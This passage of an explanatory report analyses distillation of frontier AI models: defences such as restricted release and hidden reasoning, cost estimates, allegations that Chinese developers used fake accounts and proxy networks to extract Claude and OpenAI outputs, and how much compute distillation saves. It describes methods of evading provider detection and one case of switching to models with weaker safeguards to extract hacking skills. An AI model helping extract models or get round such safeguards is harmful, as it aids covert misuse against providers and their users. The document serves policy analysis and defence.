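The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because school mathematics problems have known answers. Someone collecting legal advice or plans for an experiment can't as easily tell which answers to reject. The models were also small, and one defence's failure doesn't prove that all others would fail in the same way.

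### Restricting who gets the model

A provider can avoid most of these problems by releasing a model only to selected customers. It then has far fewer accounts to watch and knows who owns them. An outsider has to recruit or deceive one of those customers, or break into their systems, before they can query the model.

Restricted release can also delay copying until it is no longer worthwhile. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, because it appeared too late. If a provider keeps a model from the public for four months and open-weight models catch up in about the same time, an attacker who waits for the public release gains little from copying it.

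Restricting access to the model harms honest users more than any other obstacle to distillation, because most of them can't use the model at all. The provider also loses their payments. Restricting access does not prevent weight theft, so a capable state might switch to stealing the weights.

### What the obstacles add to the price

The earlier cost formula, A/p + e·r, helps compare these measures, where A is now the cost of collecting the answers and p is the chance of getting enough good ones.

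Suppose an attacker buys 1.2 million answers of 10,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, for a total of $180,000. Lambert says that getting good prompts is often the hardest part, so suppose also that the attacker prepares 75,000 prompts at $20 each, or $1.5 million. A is then about $1.7 million. Altering the answers makes them worse for every honest customer, and even if it forces the attacker to buy four times as many, A rises only to $2.2 million. That is still far below the $20 million estimated from RAND's budgets for stealing the weights of a developer at SL3.

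Account checks and traffic detection reduce p without changing the price of a query much, because an attacker that loses all its accounts halfway through may never complete the dataset. The reduction is smaller if the attacker can easily replace lost accounts, and a company with intermediaries in many countries can probably do that more easily than a small criminal group.

Hidden reasoning affects a different part of the formula, because the attacker needs more chips if the student has to learn through RL what the traces would have shown it. An extra 1,000 chips at $40,000 each would add $40 million, many times the cost of the answers. Hidden reasoning is therefore the obstacle most likely to raise the attacker's costs substantially, provided that it stays hidden and that no open-weight model can supply equally useful traces. It also inconveniences honest users relatively little, since they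 still get the answer without the working.

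## What has been alleged about DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese AI developers of distilling American models. The accusations have become much more detailed, but most of the evidence is in company logs and government files that outsiders cannot inspect.

### From R1 to the White House

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. It seemed competitive with OpenAI's o1 and was widely said to have cost about $6 million to train. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI then said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that in 2024 Microsoft's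 researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published it.

In September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, in correspondence with reviewers that *Nature* published alongside a paper on R1. It accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. R1 could therefore resemble those models to some extent even if DeepSeek never deliberately collected their answers.

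In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI made the more specific claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. OpenAI also said that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

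The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first substantial figures. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Lambert thought that DeepSeek's share was only enough to get an internal model started or run a small experiment.

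The White House made the accusation official in April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his claim that the people behind them, mostly in China, used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*.

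### How Anthropic identifies a company

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers usually go through proxy services that resell it. The accounts are in false names and may appear to be in another country. To link them to a company, Anthropic first looks for accounts that work together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

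Anthropic then compares internet addresses, other technical data attached to the requests, and sometimes reports from other companies that have seen the same activity. Anthropic says this allowed it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

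Outsiders can't check most of these allegations. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish its logs, because they contain customers' data and distillers would learn from them how they got caught. But Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. Its accusations are more credible where another company has seen the same activity, though Anthropic doesn't say which cases those are.

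Proxy services also make it harder to count each company's exchanges. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Anthropic connected to Alibaba also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that develops AI models. Anthropic could therefore have misjudged how much each company collected, even if it is right that all three were distilling Claude.

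Even perfect logs would record only what Claude was asked and what it answered. An investigator would need a model's training data, or testimony from someone who worked on it, to find out whether those answers were used to train it. Finding out whether the answers improved the model would be harder still, because it would mean training a version without them.

Some researchers have published evidence of their own distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4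 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

These papers show that Chinese developers learn from American models, and that some have been open about it. But the projects they describe are far smaller than the campaigns in Anthropic's reports and don't involve thousands of fake accounts.

### Larger numbers in September 2026

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

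| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's figure is about 80 times the one in the February report and ten times the number of examples in the OpenThoughts dataset. Lambert's dismissal of the earlier figure does not apply to this one. But some of the increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic counted over different periods.

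An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected from Claude. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems as well as to collect answers, although Anthropic says the answers helped train three generations of Qwen.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and says that both companies used saved exchanges for training. This would have given them realistic prompts as well as answers, which is valuable if good prompts are as hard to find as Lambert says.

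The company also doesn't need its own chips to answer a request it forwards. Moonshot was short of chips in July, when it had to stop registering new users a few days after releasing Kimi K3, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anthropic does not say that a chip shortage was the motive.

Distillers may get some of their data without using their own accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from firms that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' conversations with American models. Blocking every account belonging to a Chinese developer would not stop either practice.

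### The joint advisory and the $5.6 million model

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) and the smaller developer StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

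The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those indicate how much effort the companies put into collecting data, but not how much the data contributed to their models compared with their own engineering, computing power and research. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, and neither side offered a measurement.

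The advisory also includes conduct that isn't covert distillation. For example, it lists MiniMax's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. This may break Anthropic's rules, but developing software is the tool's intended use. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a fake account to distill it.

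The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it omits "the true cost of the data" from distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which estimated the cost of renting the chips for V3's training at $2 per chip-hour for 2.788 million chip-hours. The report stated that this total excluded earlier research and experiments, so people were wrong to treat it as the whole cost of developing V3 or R1.

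Paying for distilled data would probably have added little to the cost. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, ten billion tokens cost $150,000, less than 3 per cent of $5.6 million. The omission is large only if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent developing the models that DeepSeek learned from. That spending is relevant to whether anyone could have built V3 so cheaply without those models, but DeepSeek didn't pay it, and neither would another attacker who distilled them.

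The dates raise more doubt about the agencies' account. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. It later released updated versions under the same names, and the agencies may mean those.

| Teacher named in the advisory | Released | Next release of V3 or R1 |
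|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The updates could explain why the advisory includes teachers that are newer than the original models. In some cases, though, DeepSeek would have had to work very quickly or use the data only in a later version. For example, R1-0528 came out six days after Sonnet 4.

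But the updates cannot explain the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could not have collected answers from the public version of Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic didn't release it until late September. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August, which is also late for "mid-2025". The simplest explanation is that the collection continued longer than the agencies say, though they may instead have listed some of the wrong models. Either way, part of the statement is wrong, and the agencies published no data that would let a reader correct it.

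The dates also weaken the agencies' objection to the $5.6 million figure, which is for the original V3. Of the teacher models they name, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of one of them were available in time for that training run. DeepSeek may well have used data from those models, but the others came too late to affect what the original V3 cost.

### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

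Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. On several tests it came close to the best American models. Kratsios soon accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, to develop K3. According to The Insider, he described an internal platform that let Moonshot avoid detection by switching quickly between several ways of reaching American models. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but did not say how much or at which stage of training Moonshot used it.

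Lambert had already argued that Fable 5 came out too late to affect K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June. If the model became available around then, Moonshot had roughly five weeks to collect the model's answers, train on them and release K3. Moonshot had probably finished most of K3's training before Fable 5 came out.

Five weeks is still long enough to collect and use a lot of data. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and simple fine-tuning takes very little compute. But Lambert objects that fine-tuning comes early in a long process, and Fable 5's answers would have arrived near the end. So Moonshot may have used the answers, as the agencies say, but gained little from them, as Lambert argues.

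Anthropic's own evidence gives the agencies little support. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had sent the vast majority of its forwarded requests to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. Its account of Moonshot did not mention Fable 5. In the overview of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full edition of the September report, Anthropic states that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case seems to be Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes how Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities and gave up.

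Moonshot could have obtained Fable 5's answers from a reseller, or through accounts that Anthropic never connected to it. The government may also have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. But Anthropic is the company best placed to detect such a campaign, and it had a commercial interest in reporting one.

There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. After its release, a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed many of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. Lambert attributes such mistakes to training on a teacher model's text, which regularly includes the teacher's name. This fits Anthropic's claim that Moonshot distilled Opus, but it doesn't show which Claude model the text came from or how Moonshot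 got it.

Other researchers were unconvinced. Some pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and others to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The innovations don't rule out distillation, since Moonshot could have designed a better architecture and also trained the model on Claude's answers.

### China's replies and the charge of hypocrisy

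Chinese officials have been more conciliatory in private than in public. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no specific commitments. By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

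Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission. Elon Musk said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". According to Engadget, Musk admitted under cross-examination that his own company, xAI, had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. These differences in conduct are real, but they don't settle whether an AI company should be able to control what others learn from its model's answers, which is also an open legal question.

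### What the response has cost the distillers

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it, but those terms are hard to enforce against a company in China that uses false names. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American developers lobby the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

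Just Security suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access might fit the use of fake credentials better than charges of stealing trade secrets, since it is unclear whether a model's answers count as secrets. But an American court would find it very hard to bring anyone in China to trial. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at a Washington think tank, urged Congress to criminalise intentionally distilling a model in breach of its terms of service. Reuters still described distillation as legal in November 2026, so no such law seems to be in force.

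The government has done more to help American developers defend themselves. In June President Trump signed a memorandum that requires agencies to work with companies against distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already begun to share information about distillation in April. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend looking for signs such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits. The agencies also suggest secretly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model.

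The industry is divided about going further. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter calling distillation an essential technique. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. The letter asked the government to deal with unlawful extraction through specific legal and commercial measures rather than broad restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells chips to companies that build on open models.

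Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that covert, industrial-scale distillation would put sanctions "on the table", along with additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The Straits Times mentioned the threat again in November but did not report that the government had carried it out. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List. Under its proposal, if the distillation continued, the government would sanction the people and proxy services involved, and finally freeze the developers' American assets. Just Security acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting critical mineral exports.

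Zhipu's case suggests that the Entity List alone would not prevent distillation. The Commerce Department added the company in January 2025 for its role in modernising China's military. The agencies and Anthropic both accuse Zhipu of distilling American models in mid-2026, well over a year later. Export restrictions don't stop a company from buying access to Claude through a proxy service under a false name.

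Bans have not raised the price per exchange much either. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. At its peak, Alibaba was using more than 3,500 accounts to make nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Replacing 3,500 accounts every week at an assumed $50 each would cost $175,000 for about 21 million exchanges, or less than one cent per exchange.

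Restrictions on particular abilities may work better. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to distil hacking skills from Fable 5 because the model's safeguards interfered too much. Zhipu then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its employees thought were weaker. Fable 5's safeguards forced Zhipu to use an older Claude model for part of the work, but they didn't end the distillation. They would be more effective if every leading developer had equally strong safeguards.

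Some Chinese developers have also become more cautious. According to a person familiar with the discussions, they recently asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of those models' answers begins. The threat of sanctions may be part of the reason.

Sanctions and export controls can also raise the price of the chips a distiller needs for training and later use (e in the earlier cost formula). The US government announced on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

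American officials allege that some of the same companies are also evading those restrictions. Kratsios said that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, and another official claimed that DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled chips. These allegations are no easier to check than those about distillation. If both sets of allegations are true, the companies used American models' answers alongside restricted chips, not as a substitute for them.

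## How much compute distillation replaces

Someone who distils another company's model still has to train their own. They start with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) follow, with experiments throughout. The teacher model's answers help a great deal with only some of this work, and hardly help with the rest.

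### Pretraining

Answers bought through an API are far too expensive to replace pretraining text. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Buying that many from an American provider, at an assumed $25 per million tokens, would cost $370 million, compared with about $5.6 million to rent the chips that trained the model.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have used less compute than usual to pretrain V3 either, whatever it took from American models. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens of text per parameter, and gets 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size. Its formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

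Distillation can reduce the compute needed for pretraining if the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes small models trained this way on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for their teacher. Training them took between a tenth and a half of the compute used for competing small models.

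*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found limits to this saving. The experiments used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary pretraining only while the student's compute stayed below a threshold, which was higher for larger students. With enough data and compute, ordinary pretraining did at least as well. The teacher also had to exist already or have other uses, since otherwise training it used up the compute that distillation saved. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it.

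An attacker who distills from somebody else's model doesn't have to train the teacher. But closed models' APIs generally withhold the teacher's token probabilities, so training on them requires an open-weight teacher or stolen weights. A thief with a frontier model's weights can run the model on any text and record every probability, which makes stolen weights more useful than purchased answers for training a smaller model.

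Many attackers will skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model. This saves more compute than anything else in this section, but the saving comes from the pretraining the model's publisher already did, not from distilling the teacher.

### Generating the data and training on it

Suppose a teacher with N_T active parameters writes D tokens, and a student with N_S active parameters trains on them once. The compute is about

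2·N_T·D + 6·N_S·D

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides the compute for distillation into the teacher's inference and the student's training. The teacher's inference uses more compute if the teacher is more than three times the size of the student. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured electricity use and found that when students trained on synthetic examples, generating the answers used most of the energy. Distillation was competitive on energy only when several training runs shared the teacher's output.

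An API customer avoids the first term because the provider's chips do that work. For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by Nathan Lambert in February 2026, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". Lambert estimated that the campaigns Anthropic had just attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

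For a student the size of V3, the upper estimate is small beside pretraining:

| Work | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Generating the answers with a model of V3's size | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| Training on them once | 400 billion | 8.9 × 10^22 | 2.7% |

Inference uses chips less efficiently than training, so the middle row understates the hardware needed. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's own service, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 104,000 chip-hours, or 400 chips for 11 days. A frontier teacher may need much more compute per token. If it needed ten times as much, the same 400 chips would take three and a half months.

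Producing a dataset can also take far more computation than its length suggests. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which consumes many tokens for each one that ends up in training. He helped build Olmo 3, an open model, and says the project used millions of GPU-hours for synthetic data, which is in the same range as V3's entire training. Distillation at this stage could therefore save anywhere from about 1 per cent of the compute for a V3-sized pretraining run to as much as the whole run, depending on how much processing the developer hands over.

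The student model must still be trained on the teacher's answers, but this takes little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion.

At this stage, the teacher model mainly replaces human experts. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra pointed out in June 2026 that American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. He sees this as distilling from humans, and thinks Chinese developers distil from American models instead because it is much cheaper. The newsletter Interconnected reported on visits to several leading Chinese developers and found no comparable industry in China. One team had tried local data vendors but gave up because the quality was poor.

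Interconnected concludes that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are desperate for data, and that developers inside large technology groups have less need to. Anthropic's later report attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, which counts against the second claim. But chips are still a poor substitute for good examples when an attacker is short of them, and tighter chip controls won't make those examples less useful.

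### What the tokens cost

At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $3.75 million to $10 million. At the $15 used earlier, they would cost $2.25 million to $6 million.

The real bill was probably lower. Providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and an agent's exchanges are mostly input, such as instructions, files and records of earlier steps. If four-fifths of the tokens were input at $5 per million, the average price would be $9 per million and the total bill $1.35 million to $3.6 million. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which can be much cheaper than paying by the token.

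Even so, a need for processing power does not explain these purchases well. A developer that rented chips at $2 an hour and ran a model like DeepSeek's could generate 400 billion tokens for about $207,000. The answers from American models would cost $10 million, nearly 50 times as much. They might be worth that price, but only because they are better than the answers the developer's own model can generate.

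Lambert gives a more practical reason to prefer an API. Getting into a forbidden one is far easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips, and paying per use avoids the financial commitment of a large cluster. He is right about the convenience, but the comparison makes distillation look like a better substitute than it is, because tens of thousands of smuggled chips could do vastly more. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, $10 million would buy only 250 chips, and even the expensive teacher described above would use only a few hundred chips for a few months.

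The later campaigns were larger. On Lambert's assumptions about their length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter of V3's pretraining data. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $38 million to $94 million. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the exchanges were that long.

### Reinforcement learning

A teacher model helps much less once RL begins, because the student has to learn from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert says generating those attempts accounts for most of the compute.

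The teacher can shorten the beginning of training, though. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts at each problem. All eight fail on 92 per cent of the problems. The student learns nothing from these because every attempt has the same score, so none is better than the average. If fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning first raises the success rate to 25 per cent, all eight fail on only 10 per cent of the problems. The share of computation the student learns from rises from 8 to 90 per cent.

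Millidge thinks such a start is helpful but not necessary. A developer can have a model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on its own correct answers until RL starts working, although this wastes some compute. DeepSeek's R1 paper described a model that learned to reason through RL alone, starting from a purely pretrained base, though the results were less polished and the training less efficient. Millidge thinks it is harder to build varied training tasks and graders that the model cannot cheat, which each developer has to do for itself.

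The last part is doubtful, because a teacher model can also help make the tasks. Anthropic says one aim of the campaigns was to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that RL requires.

Some evidence also suggests that RL mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises research in which RL made models more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but the original models did as well or better when allowed many attempts. Distillation could add reasoning the student lacked. If so, a developer with a weak base model gains more from a teacher than Millidge allows. But distillation can't be the only way to add reasoning, since the developer of the best model has no stronger model to learn from.

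A newer technique, on-policy distillation, reduces the compute needed for RL itself. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token in it, instead of giving the whole answer a single mark at the end. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which on-policy distillation brought a small model to 74.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL took 17,920. The paper also describes a later experiment that reached 70 per cent with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute used by its comparison method.

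An outsider can't easily get this saving from a closed model. In the version *Motif 3* (2026) describes, the student's developer needs the probability the teacher would have given to each token the student generated, which a text-only API does not provide. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the teachers are DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields with SFT and RL, then combines them into one model through on-policy distillation, so it still needs the compute for the specialists' RL.

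A thief with a frontier model's weights could use that model as a teacher and might avoid much of the RL. Stolen weights can therefore replace more training compute than stolen answers, even if the thief wants to build a different model.

### The experiments a follower can skip

Since developers spend most of their compute on experiments, a follower could save the most by avoiding the leader's dead ends. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation allows this by letting a company imitate a model with less research and development and start from a better position on the next one. They concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed".

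A follower can save some compute without distillation. After OpenAI released o1, other developers knew that reasoning models worked, and several built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek might have saved a lot of compute by knowing what to aim for. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but suspects DeepSeek of extracting it anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from distillation and how much from knowing that reasoning models worked.

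A follower also learns little from a model's answers about how the developer kept a large training run stable or which architectures it rejected. The follower has to work these things out itself or read about them elsewhere. Distillation requires some experiments of its own. Lambert says that researchers have often seen a teacher's data unexpectedly make a student worse, and the OpenThoughts recipe took many trials to find. MiniMax uses most of its compute for experiments despite relying heavily on Claude.

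Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer uses 60 per cent of its compute for experiments, 20 per cent for pretraining, 15 per cent for RL and 5 per cent for generating data and fine-tuning. If distilling from a teacher model removed the need for a third of the experiments and all of the data generation and fine-tuning, the developer would save 25 per cent of its compute. That is useful, but far too little to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

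### A smaller model for the same score

The developer can save more compute if it accepts a smaller model. Epoch AI compares R1 with the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The MATH and AIME benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
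| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation gave these models MATH scores that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, would have taken only several times more. The 7-billion-parameter model almost matches R1 on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on GPQA Diamond, so how much compute distillation replaced depends on which test the developer cares about.

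Epoch AI tentatively estimates that a follower can get close to the frontier in broad ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Some of the evidence is indirect. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the probably much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, though OpenAI's mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of knowledge.

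The estimate of "several times" also depends on the leader not benefiting from distillation. Frontier developers distil their own unreleased models, with full access to the output probabilities. If both sides cut the compute they need by the same factor, the follower is as far behind as before.

### Substitute or complement

The NSA, CISA and the FBI take the broadest view of the savings, saying that distillation gives Chinese companies significantly shorter development times and lower training costs. Their advisory adds that it can reduce the need for compute, electricity and foundational research, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Epoch's estimate is compatible with these claims, but it doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, because a company that saves two-thirds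 of its compute still needs the remaining third and people who know how to use it.

The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who thought Kimi K3's results were "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, attributed the results to a talented team whose work on RL, architecture and data made up for much of its shortage of chips. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so the shortage may have been smaller than it looked.

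Lambert expects distillation to become less important. When most of a model's improvement after pretraining came from SFT, a good teacher could supply much of it. Developers now get more of the improvement from RL, which they have to run themselves. This argument is convincing for distillation from text bought through an API. It is weaker for on-policy distillation, which becomes more valuable as RL takes more compute. However, on-policy distillation requires the student's developer to have access to the teacher's probabilities.

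Anthropic goes further and says that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so export controls restrain distillation as well as direct training. Taken literally, the claim about extraction is wrong, because the provider's chips generate the answers, and 400 billion tokens of text would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Training a V3-sized student on them once would take about 72,000 chip-hours, or about 400 chips for a week. But Anthropic is right about the steps before and after extraction, because a student needs a strong base model and plenty of RL to compete with its teacher, and both take large clusters.

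Two goods are substitutes if having one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Distillation can be either a substitute for compute or a complement to it. It is a substitute for a criminal group that wants a model for one narrow task. The group can fine-tune an open-weight model on a few billion tokens of another model's answers, so it doesn't need the thousands of chips it would take to develop the same skill from scratch.

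For a company trying to match the frontier, weight theft and distillation mostly complement compute. In the RL example, a good start raised the useful share of the computation from 8 to 90 per cent, so the student learned about eleven times as much per chip-hour at that point in training. A company that can improve its model this quickly has a stronger reason to get more chips, unless it only wants to reach a fixed target, which is rarely true of companies in a race.

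### Whether a student can pass its teacher

*Interconnected* claims that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. If that were true, a follower who relied on distillation would always stay behind, and American developers might tolerate some distillation.

Experiments contradict the claim that a student can't outperform its teacher. Some of the students Busbridge and colleagues trained predicted text better than their teachers did. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model running inside a program that called it repeatedly and combined the results. A student of the same size never matched this teacher under any variation of its training, but a 4-billion-parameter student surpassed it. The larger model may have been better from the start, so its performance isn't necessarily due to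 the teacher.

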